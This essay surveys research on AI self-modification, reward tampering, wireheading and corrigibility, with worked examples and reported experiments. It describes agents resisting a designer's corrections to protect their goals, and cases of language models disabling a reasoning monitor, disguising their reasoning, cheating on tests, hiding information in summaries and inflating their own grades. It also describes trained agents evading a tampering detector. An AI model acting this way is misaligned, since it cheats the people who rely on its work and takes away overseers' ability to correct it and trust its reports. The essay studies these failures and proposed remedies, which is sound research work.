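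In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Stephen Omohundro argues that trying to stop an agent from improving itself would probably fail. An agent that stood to gain from rewriting itself would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it an aversion to editing its own code, it could build a second program to do the calculations that its own code could not.

One of his examples is a chess machine with a counter that records its wins. If its utility is the number of games it wins, not the number in the counter, it can predict that it would win fewer games if it changed itself to spend its time increasing the counter, so it has a reason not to make that change.

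Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine claims of this kind for an agent with randomly selected desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires, as Omohundro predicted. Omohundro also expected agents to make choices that promote their own survival, but Gallow gives no better than even odds of that.

### A machine that needs proof

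The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described, in *Goedel Machines*, a machine that rewrites itself only when doing so serves its present goal. This Gödel machine starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the world, perhaps badly. The other searches through pairs of a proposed rewrite and a possible proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved, from the axioms in its initial program, that rewriting now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

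This is a demanding test, because leaving the program as it is keeps open the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would bring the machine a total utility of 8.7, but it can expect 8.9 if it keeps searching. The required proof does not exist, so the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is the best of the relevant ones, given its resources and its initial search method. He explains on Serious Science that the proof must also account for later changes the rewrite might lead to, so a useful first change cannot lead to a destructive second one.

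The machine may also rewrite its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is useful according to its present function. But some real improvements cannot be proved useful, because of the limits on proof that the logician Kurt Gödel discovered, and a machine that learns about the world from noisy observations can seldom prove anything about its future success.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proofs with experiments. A coding agent modifies its own code, and the system tests each new version on a benchmark of programming tasks. It keeps an archive of these versions and picks some to modify further. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) objects that such systems keep the evaluation criterion fixed, which leaves them open to reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task. Its own system also searches for better evaluators to score the agents, but it adopts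 a new one only after checking it against correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator and that the agents cannot control.

### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and found two kinds of agent for which the argument fails. In their model, each action combines an ordinary action, such as cleaning, with a choice of the utility function or policy that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but if an agent with this power would not misuse it, an agent with less power has fewer opportunities to do so.

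Learning does not count as a change of policy in this model, because a policy maps whole histories to actions. An agent can follow one policy and still act differently as its history grows. A robot that plugs itself into a computer to patch its code does change its policy, as does a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock.

Suppose the cleaning robot's current utility function gives 0.85 for each step it spends cleaning and 0.6 for each step it spends idle, with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot can keep this function and go on cleaning, or it can clean for one more step while installing a function that always returns 1, and then idle forever. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that compare these options differently.

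| Agent | Utility function that scores later steps | Policy assumed to choose later actions | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future, with the same result | 10 | 8.5 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 8.5 | 8.5 | Either |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | 6.25 | 8.5 | Declines |

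If the robot never rewrites its function, all three agents expect 0.85 at every step, which adds up to 0.85/(1 − 0.9) = 8.5. The hedonistic agent scores each later step with the function it will have by then, so it values rewriting at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Everitt and colleagues proved that installing the constant function is always optimal for such an agent, because no utility in their model can exceed 1.

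Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. After that, its only concern is that someone might restore the old function. The new function gives it no reason to choose one chess move over another, just as the cleaning robot would have none to prefer idling to breaking the vase. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, while in milder cases it does not care whether anyone shuts it down.

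The ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. It therefore expects to go on cleaning after rewriting its function, and calculates a value of 8.5 whether or not it does the rewrite. By the second theorem, self-modification never affects the value such an agent calculates, so the agent may modify itself at any time, for no reason. If the robot happens to rewrite its function, it gets 6.25 by its original function instead of the 8.5 it expected. Designers tend to build ignorant agents when they assume that an agent's actions can affect only the outside world, as the definition of AIXI does.

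The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it foresees that its changed self will idle. It values the rewrite at

0.85 + 0.9 × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 0.85 + 5.4 = 6.25

and declines. The third theorem states that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function.

In the proof, the agent can switch to a new program that would act worse than its present one after some possible percept. The present program does at least as well after every percept and better after that one. Since the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, switching has a lower expected utility than keeping the present program, so an optimal policy will not switch. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

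The theorem still permits harmless changes. A realistic robot can install a faster program that cleans in the same way. It can even install one that would smash the vase after entering the cellar, as long as that program never takes the robot there.

Hibbard had proved a similar result in 2012, but he assumed that an agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. That assumption would also stop the ignorant robot from rewriting its function, since the robot sees no gain in doing so. The newer theorem is more useful for safety because it covers realistic agents that break ties arbitrarily.

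### When the agent cannot prevent the change

The three agents also differ when someone else is going to change the utility function. A commenter on Heinisch's earlier essay, *Universal agents and utility functions*, describes an agent that chooses A or B twice. The agent knows that a program will replace its first utility function with a second one between the two choices.

| Choices | Utility under the first function | Utility under the second function |
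|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent starts with A because it expects to choose A again and get 10. By the second choice it has the second function, so it chooses B and gets −1 by its original utility function. A realistic agent foresees that it will choose B the second time whatever it does now, so it starts with B and gets 1. A hedonistic agent starts with A because it will value the result at 10 when the result arrives.

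Heinisch had compared three designs and tentatively favoured one much like the hedonistic agent. She rejected another, which resembles the ignorant agent, because it makes plans it will not carry out. In the discussion, another commenter proposed the realistic agent, which judges the future by its present utility function but predicts its later choices from its later utility functions.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

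Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They accept that preserving a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, but they think rationality only requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. Once an agent has abandoned a goal, rationality no longer requires it to pursue that goal, so the agent never neglects a goal it still has.

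A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argues that deciding not to press it is irrational, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it. Southan answers that Marian can judge the future by her present goal and still regard an unpainted wall as irrelevant in a future where she no longer has that goal.

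The disagreement is about what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue, a bare wall is a reason to press the button, whatever she will want tomorrow. If she only wants to avoid failing at the goals she has at the time, she loses nothing by giving up the goal. Southan and his co-authors are right that an agent could have goals of the second kind, and the theorems about hedonistic and ignorant agents also describe agents that don't protect their goals. But a designer who gives a realistic robot a utility function over the state of a flat has given it a goal of the first kind. Southan says his argument is not a prediction of what an AI system will do.

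### What the theorem assumes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its percepts depend on the changes it makes to itself; only its ordinary actions affect the world. This assumption excludes all three exceptions to goal preservation that Omohundro lists.

Omohundro describes three cases in which an agent might change its own utility function. In the first, the function refers to itself, such as one that counts how long the stored function has the value zero. The best way to maximise it is to change what is stored. In the second, the function is so large that the agent would benefit from deleting parts it never expects to use. In the third, which Omohundro credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, an agent may gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and letting others see it. Omohundro considers the first two cases unlikely and finds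 the third more interesting.

Suppose a thief can take parcels worth 2 units of utility from a delivery robot, and chasing him would lower the robot's utility by 3. The thief knows that the robot won't chase him, so he steals. If the robot gives itself an extra utility of 4 for catching thieves, and the thief can verify this, he stays away. The robot is then better off by 2 according to its original utility function. A realistic robot would therefore make the change if it knew that others could read its code.

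Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and how. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that installs an update without knowing that the update alters its goals. Their model leaves out changes made by anyone other than the agent.

The theorem does not rule out input tampering either. In the chess example, a realistic agent would not replace its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win every time. A realistic robot whose function returns the camera's reading would still cover the camera with a picture, without changing its utility function. If the picture can never come off, the old function will always return 1, and the robot no longer has a reason to refuse a rewrite. Although the theorem shows that the agent keeps its goal, the designer still has to choose a goal that the delusion box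 cannot satisfy.

### Could a self-improving machine make a mistake?

*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes a consensus that agents able to predict the effects of changing themselves will not change their goals. It quotes a thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want to kill anyone, so he refuses the pill if he correctly predicts its effect.

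Yampolskiy objects that a real agent that finds a pill does not know what the pill does. It can analyse the pill but can't predict every consequence of taking it. He imagines an agent that judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy. One decision in a hundred would be wrong, and a machine that makes trillions of decisions per second would go wrong as soon as someone turned it on.

This exaggerates the danger. Few of those decisions would concern the agent's own goals, and a wrong judgement does damage only if it leads the agent to approve a harmful change. An agent that knows its error rate can also allow for it. Suppose the cleaning robot considers a rewrite that will probably make it more efficient but has a 1% chance of ruining its goal, so that it earns nothing afterwards. It has a total utility of 8.5 to lose, so it should accept only if 0.99 times the gain is more than 0.01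 × 8.5, which requires a gain of more than about 0.086.

But the robot will take the risk for a larger gain, and the risks add up. If each accepted rewrite has an independent 1% chance of ruining the goal, the goal has a 37% chance of being intact after 100 rewrites and less than a 1% chance after 500. Yampolskiy's worry therefore applies even to an agent that weighs every risk correctly, as long as it keeps finding improvements worth the risk.

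Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They limit the total probability that the machine will ever accept a change that brings no improvement. With a limit of 5%, for example, the machine could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first proposed change, 1.25% on the second, and so on, halving each time. The total would never exceed 5%, however many changes the machine considered. But later changes need stronger and stronger evidence, so the machine misses more real improvements. The guarantee covers only the specified evaluation objective, and it requires statistical tests that are valid for the data.

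Yampolskiy adds that the value of a change depends on how much weight an agent gives to the future. For the realistic robot, rewriting loses 0.25 at every step after the first, or 0.25 × γ/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. The loss is 2.25 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.03 when γ is 0.1. When γ is 0, only the present step counts, so the robot has no reason to refuse the rewrite.

He also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself easier ones. A hedonistic agent would reason this way, but a realistic agent could understand why its designers built it without adopting that purpose, just as a woman can know that her desires evolved because they helped spread genes and still not want children. The suggestion matters more for systems whose designers don't know whether they have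 built a hedonistic or a realistic agent.

Yampolskiy's real examples come from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to discover new ideas and improve its own rules. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, which let it meet its goal by doing nothing. On another occasion, a rule earned a high rating by finding other highly rated rules and listing itself as one of their proposers.

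Lenat solved this by keeping the code that judged success separate from the code Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy expects this separation to work for early systems but to fail against a superintelligent one, which could break through the protection or persuade someone else to remove it. Eurisko shows that a self-modifying program can ruin its own goals. It is weaker evidence about realistic agents, since nothing in Lenat's account suggests that Eurisko predicted what it would do under its new rules.

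### The cost of a stable goal

An agent that protects its utility function will also protect a mistaken one. Suppose the designer learns that the vase is a family heirloom and realises that she has undervalued it. She wants to install a new function under which the robot will run the careful programme instead of the fast one. The robot's present function gives the careful programme 0.8 per step and the fast one 0.85. If she makes the change after the next step, the robot can expect

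0.85 + 0.9 × 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 0.85 + 7.2 = 8.05

by its present function, compared with 8.5 if it stops her. It should therefore resist whenever resistance costs less than 0.45. Convincing the robot that she has made a mistake would not help, because its function scores the state of the flat and not whether she chose the function well.

Everitt and colleagues state this consequence without proving it, because their model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. The consequence also does not follow for every utility function. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, about self-preservation, that what helps an agent achieve one goal may not help it achieve all its goals taken together. If the robot's function also subtracted 1 for obstructing its owner, the robot would lose more by resisting than the 0.45 it gained.

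A realistic agent may also remove features that its designers included on purpose. If they build it to replace its utility function with a better one as it learns what people want, it has a reason to stop learning and keep its current function. It may also remove deliberate exploration. Suppose the cleaning robot takes a random action at 5% of its steps, and a random action yields 0.6 on average instead of 0.85. According to the robot's current beliefs, exploring lowers its expected utility by 0.0125 per step, or 0.125 in total, so it would gain by deleting the code that makes it explore, but it would then lose the chance to discover that those beliefs were wrong.

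The hedonistic robot is no easier to correct, because restoring its old function would end its perfect score. The ignorant robot would let the designer install her new function, since it calculates a score of 8.5 either way, but it would also let a vandal install a harmful one. Designs such as the one in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) are meant to make an agent accept updates without giving it a reason to tamper with its own goal.

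## Can an agent be designed to accept correction without tampering?

A robot that protects its utility function also resists its designer's corrections. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare designs that give an agent no reason to tamper, including some that still let the designer correct it.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

They use causal influence diagrams, which show each of the agent's decisions as a square, each reward as a diamond and everything else that matters as circles. Solid arrows run from causes to their possible effects, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

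An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of solid arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards. If a robot earns reward for where a rock ends up, the diagram contains the path

action → position of the rock → reward

and the robot may have a reason to move the rock. If no arrows lead from the colour of the rock to any reward, it has no reason to paint it. The method can prove only that an incentive is absent, because an arrow means that an effect is possible and its actual size may be zero.

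If something affects an agent's rewards only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from changing it only by making it more informative. For example, a robot that uses a gauge only to decide what to do might wipe the dirt off it, but would gain nothing by painting a false reading on it.

### Rocks and diamonds

The running example of Everitt and colleagues is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, fix the reward at every step:

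reward = diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area + rock setting × rocks in the goal area

The designer wants diamonds, but the program starts with its rewards set to −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent walks onto the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip either setting by stepping on a square of its own. With one diamond and one rock in the grid, the rewards per step are as follows.

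| In the goal area | Settings at the start | After the user's correction | With both settings at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Five kinds of agent behave quite differently here, even if each does as well as possible by its own standard.

| Agent | What it uses to score future states | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | The settings in force at each future step | Sets both to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
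| Current-reward agent that plans around later changes | Its present settings | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Current-reward agent that ignores later changes | Its present settings | Passes the user on its way, then collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | Its beliefs about a fixed intended reward | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual agent | The settings that a safe policy would have led to | Collects diamonds |

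The standard agent tampers because its actions can change the settings that determine its reward, shown in its diagram as the path action → settings → reward. It would lack an incentive to tamper only if the settings already gave every state the maximum reward.

A current-reward agent scores the whole future by the settings it has now. If θₖ stands for the settings at step k, it maximises

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

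where the standard agent would use θₖ₊₁ for the next state, θₖ₊₂ for the one after, and so on. Flipping a setting no longer raises the score directly. But the agent may work against itself over time, pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out to make room for diamonds because someone has changed the settings.

If the agent foresees this, its diagram contains a longer path:

action → later settings → later action → later state → reward by the present settings

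The realistic agent of the 2016 model walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks, because after a correction it would collect diamonds, which its present settings score at −1 each. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only aim such an agent can have for its settings is to preserve them. The settings must affect the world only through the agent's actions, they must carry no information about how the world works, and the reward must depend on the rocks and diamonds, not on the settings. In a grid where the user's reaction to a flipped setting revealed something useful, such as the location of more rocks, the agent might flip the setting just to see the reaction.

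The other current-reward agent plans as if its present settings will guide all its later actions. It therefore gains nothing by taking the longer path to avoid the user, and it goes directly to the rocks across the user's square, where it receives the correction. It then replans with the new settings and collects diamonds. Failing to anticipate changes to its own settings lets the user repair a mistake here, but it was a fault in the 2016 model, because such an agent might rewrite its own goal for no reason.

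The fault remains, however. If a settings square lay on the shortest route, this agent would walk over it and flip the setting. If the user stood off its route, the agent would never go to get the correction. The design also assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can read the settings, the agent may gain by changing them, as with the delivery robot that met a thief.

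Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these two agents depends on whether accidental changes or uncorrected mistakes are the greater worry. Designers may also make the choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. SARSA, a common algorithm, estimates the value of an action from what the agent will actually do next, and agents trained with some versions may plan around later changes. Q-learning uses the best available next action instead, and agents trained with it may ignore later changes.

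### Learning what the designer intended

A direct learner has no settings to protect. It assumes that there is one intended reward, which nothing it does can alter, and treats what the user tells it as evidence. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.7 that the designer wants rocks and 0.3 that she wants diamonds, and it can keep one item in the goal area. A rock is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per step. If it thinks the user's answers are right 95% of the time and the user answers "diamonds", its probability for diamonds rises to

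0.3 × 0.95 ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89.

Asking first is worth an average of 0.9 per step across both possible answers, so the agent goes straight to the user. It gains nothing by flipping a setting itself, because its own change is no evidence of what the designer wants.

This agent does have an incentive to seek information, which can be a problem. A fully reliable answer would be worth 1 per step instead of 0.9, so the agent would give up some utility to get one. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

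The design also depends on the 95% figure. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how reliable the user is, and the designer has to supply that figure. If she wrongly set it at 50%, the user's answer would leave the probability for diamonds at 0.3, and the agent would ignore the correction and collect rocks. A standard way to fill this gap is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally to get the task done, but that assumption does not cover feedback the agent has corrupted.

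A counterfactual agent avoids this difficulty by estimating what the settings would have been if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Its real actions can't change what would have happened under the safe policy, so it gains nothing by tampering. The prediction is sound only if the same stable causes determine the user's corrections in both the real and the imagined world.

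The agent may also ignore a real correction that the safe policy would never have prompted. Suppose the user sees the agent about to crush a cat with a diamond and tells it to stop rewarding itself for diamonds on that side of the grid. Under the safe policy, the agent would have been standing next to the user and the cat would have been in no danger. The user would not have given the instruction, so the agent ignores it.

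Unlike a current-reward agent, both kinds of learner can prepare for several possible goals, but they may need a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by building a learner that ignores future changes to its own learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace that process with a fixed reward, and the agent would have no incentive to resist.

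### Rewards as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed an agent that learns from an ordinary reward signal. The agent assigns a probability C(u) to each utility function u that the designer might have, and updates these probabilities when it receives a reward. Without a further restriction, this agent still tampers.

Their example involves chess, but the same numbers work for an agent that can reach only a rock. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the designer wanting diamonds, in which case moving the rock to the goal area scores −1, and 1/3 to the designer wanting rocks, in which case it scores +1. Leaving the rock alone scores 0 either way. The agent could push the rock into the goal area and jam its reward sensor at +1, which would produce evidence for the goal that is easiest to satisfy. Because it treats any reward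 as accurate evidence of what the designer wanted, it predicts that it will then be certain the designer wanted rocks, and it values this plan at 1.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint on actions. B(r|s) is the probability with which the agent expects to see reward r in state s. C(r|s) is the probability, according to its beliefs about the designer's goal, that s really has utility r. The agent may take an action only if

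B(r|s) = C(r|s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. With a jammed sensor, the agent expects to see +1 with probability 1, but its beliefs about the goal give the rock only a 1/3 chance of deserving it. The constraint therefore forbids the plan. Pushing the rock with a working sensor is allowed and scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent leaves the rock alone.

They prove that the value of any permitted action a is the sum, over states and utility functions, of

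P(s|a) × C(u) × u(s)

and the reward has dropped out. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives, but it can't expect in advance that an action will push its beliefs in a particular direction. Someone who looks in a fridge may find out that there is milk, but deciding to look should not make milk more likely.

The designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering, which is an advantage. Some distorted sensors still pass the test. If the agent leaves the rock alone, every reward is 0, so a sensor that swaps +1 and −1 makes no difference. The swap fails by Everitt and Hutter's own definition when the two goals disagree about the state, although they state that it passes. With the rock in the goal area, the agent would expect +1 with probability 2/3, not 1/3.

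In a toy simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, a standard agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most parameter settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the two sets of probabilities to agree whenever the sensor works. The designer can arrange this only if there are some states in which she knows the sensor works. If she calibrated the agent with a sensor already stuck at +1, the agent could treat later tampering as normal.

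### Tests with trained agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested these ideas on neural networks in a simulated 3D world in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The agent collects apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, so it can change the feedback by pushing or throwing them. In their method, a supervisor scores actions by their long-term merit, and the agent maximizes only immediate approval. At each step, the agent takes one action and asks the supervisor to score another, with both drawn independently from the same policy.

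Suppose collecting an apple deserves an approval score of 1, and pushing a block deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for the apple and 10 for the block. If it instead takes each action half the time and independently chooses which action to ask about, the extra 10 is added equally often to the scores for both. The average scores are then 6 for the apple and 5 for the block, so the apple keeps its lead of 1.

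| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an agent that did not train against it, but the agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and escaped detection in 46% of episodes. Most of the improvement in the table came from approval, and asking about an independent action removed what was left above the 6% baseline. The method assumes that tampering shifts all scores equally, so it would fail if the agent could raise the score for one particular answer, such as "push the block". The approval scores also came from a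 network trained on the true reward, and few human supervisors could judge long-term merit that well.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also train agents on immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be. In the causal diagram, this removes every path from an action to later rewards. One of their tests is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent trained to look far ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes into the hole for a double reward. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

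They also trained a Gemini model to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on them from the summary. They built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, but under MONA it did not. The model hid nationality again when approval for a summary depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible, not how it turned out. This rules out both harmful plans and brilliant ones that the overseer can't follow, but it doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step.

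Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the shortest possible path from action to reward by training two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When the models still graded themselves but the grade did not affect their reward, their grades for summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when it did. Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence.

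Limiting how much reward an agent can get does not prevent tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested bounded "homeostatic" rewards, which are meant to leave an agent satisfied once some quantity reaches its target level. The agents tampered in all 80 runs. In two of the tests, they solved the task in all 20 runs when tampering was impossible, but when it was possible they solved it in only one run of one test and none of the other.

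### Keeping a good goal and accepting a better one

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the current-reward idea into a training method. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the system simulates further training with and without it. It then scores the two resulting policies using its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. If the scores are always within ε of the policies' true returns, the system never accepts an experience that makes the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε.

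Their tests included a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10. An ordinary learner pursued the rocks. The new method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven environments tested. But a simpler method, which froze the reward estimates after early training and let the agent learn from everything, did equally well in five of them. It failed badly in a grid where a supervisor was sometimes absent, so the new method's extra check is useful mainly when the early estimates contain errors.

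The method needs early experience without any tampering, and without such experience it did no better than the ordinary learner. In another environment, a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, and the method worked only because the researchers gave it a model of the plants' true state. This kind of input tampering needs a separate remedy, such as belief-based rewards.

The method also resembles the agent that walks around the user. In the original grid, where the settings start out wrong, the method would probably discard the experiences that could teach it to collect diamonds. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor starting estimate can entrench bad preferences.

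In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson tries to make an agent accept corrections without seeking them. Suppose that, by the agent's current settings, the direct route to the rocks is worth 10 if it refuses the user's correction and 4 if it accepts, while a detour around the user is worth 9. Hudson first lets the agent refuse corrections without penalty, so it doesn't need the detour to avoid them. He then replaces its goal with a reward, given when it chooses an action, that equals what the action would be worth if the agent refused correction, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, the direct route scores 10.1 with acceptance and 10 without, and the detour scores at most 9.1, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts the correction. It also has no reason to seek a correction, because the bonus is the same whether or not one comes.

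The agent must optimize only for this immediate reward, and avoiding correction by other means must reduce that reward at least slightly. Otherwise, the agent might use those other means. In a grid where a tile sometimes triggered a shutdown, agents trained with this reward usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in several more obvious ways almost never did. One of those ways was to give a large bonus for each correction. In a second grid, that bonus led agents to pass up nearby fruit and look for places where they would be corrected.

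### The reward still has to be right

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the user always knows the right settings and needs only two numbers to express them. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to find a good reward function for a real task. If the designer's program counted glass as diamonds, all the agents that collect diamonds would also collect glass, without tampering with anything. The user could correct the program, but only after noticing the glass. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent goes round collecting boosts instead of finishing the course. Their check does not flag this behavior if the reward estimates already assign a high value to boosts.

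Feedback can also go wrong without any incentive to corrupt it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human feedback can reinforce unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand, even if nobody has poisoned the data and the model has no information that it is being trained. A causal influence diagram would not reveal this, because it shows what an agent could gain by influencing something, not what it influences by accident. Retraining may also fail to remove unwanted behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models, trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of trials. Neither retraining nor training the models to be harmless stopped this completely.

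Hudson's test on language models shows that accepting correction is different from having a good goal. Three models had to write code for tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they meant to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in 92% of cases, because the goal in the prompt was still to pass the tests. They could follow the transformed goal when a prompt spelled it out, but the test does not show that training would instil it.

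## Do trained AI systems pursue the score instead of the task?

The language models in Hudson's test got their goal from a prompt. But much of what a model does in practice depends on its training. A grader, often automatic, scores the model's outputs, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model trained this way might do its tasks because users or developers want them done. Or it might be reward-seeking, choosing actions because it believes the grader rewards them, even when developers or users want something else.

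### What reward does during training

People often say that reinforcement learning teaches an agent to maximise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this confuses the training algorithm with the agent it produces. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which are a common way to train neural networks. The agent takes an action a in situation s and receives a reward R. In the simplest version, the algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters θ by

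change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is a small step size, π(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the action, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward only sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces something the agent has already done. The network doesn't have to receive R as an input or predict it.

Turner imagines an agent that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. The reward strengthens the computations active in the agent's network at the time, which are about rubbish, bins and movements. The agent may later learn that the button causes the reinforcement, but it still has no reason to seize the button, because its training has never strengthened a choice made to get the button pressed. If the agent has come to want rubbish in bins, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing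 it would train the agent to press buttons instead.

Training also cannot reinforce an action that the agent never tries. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 0.85 for cleaning and would earn 1 for covering its camera, but at the start it covers the camera only once in a million steps. In 10,000 steps of training, it has about a 1% chance of covering the camera even once. If it never does, it learns to clean, even though covering the camera would have scored higher.

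Training selects for high reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then an agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to reach red things would all earn the same reward.

### When the grader makes mistakes

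That last argument holds only if the agent is rewarded exactly when it does the task, and real graders make mistakes. Suppose an agent can solve 90% of its programming tasks, and the grader can be fooled on half of the rest. An agent that only solves tasks earns reward on 90% of them, while one that also fools the grader whenever it can earns reward on 95%. Training will tend to favour the agent that fools the grader, if it tries this often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it.

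Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition, but he doubts that real systems come to resemble it. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Even a simple training algorithm can produce a network that learns from reward on its own. One example is Cohen's agent, which must work out from the score what each new video game requires.

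Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he argued that an agent would have no concept of reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about reward to reinforce. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he therefore considers reward optimisation more likely than he used to. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. To disprove this prediction, a system would have to choose reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

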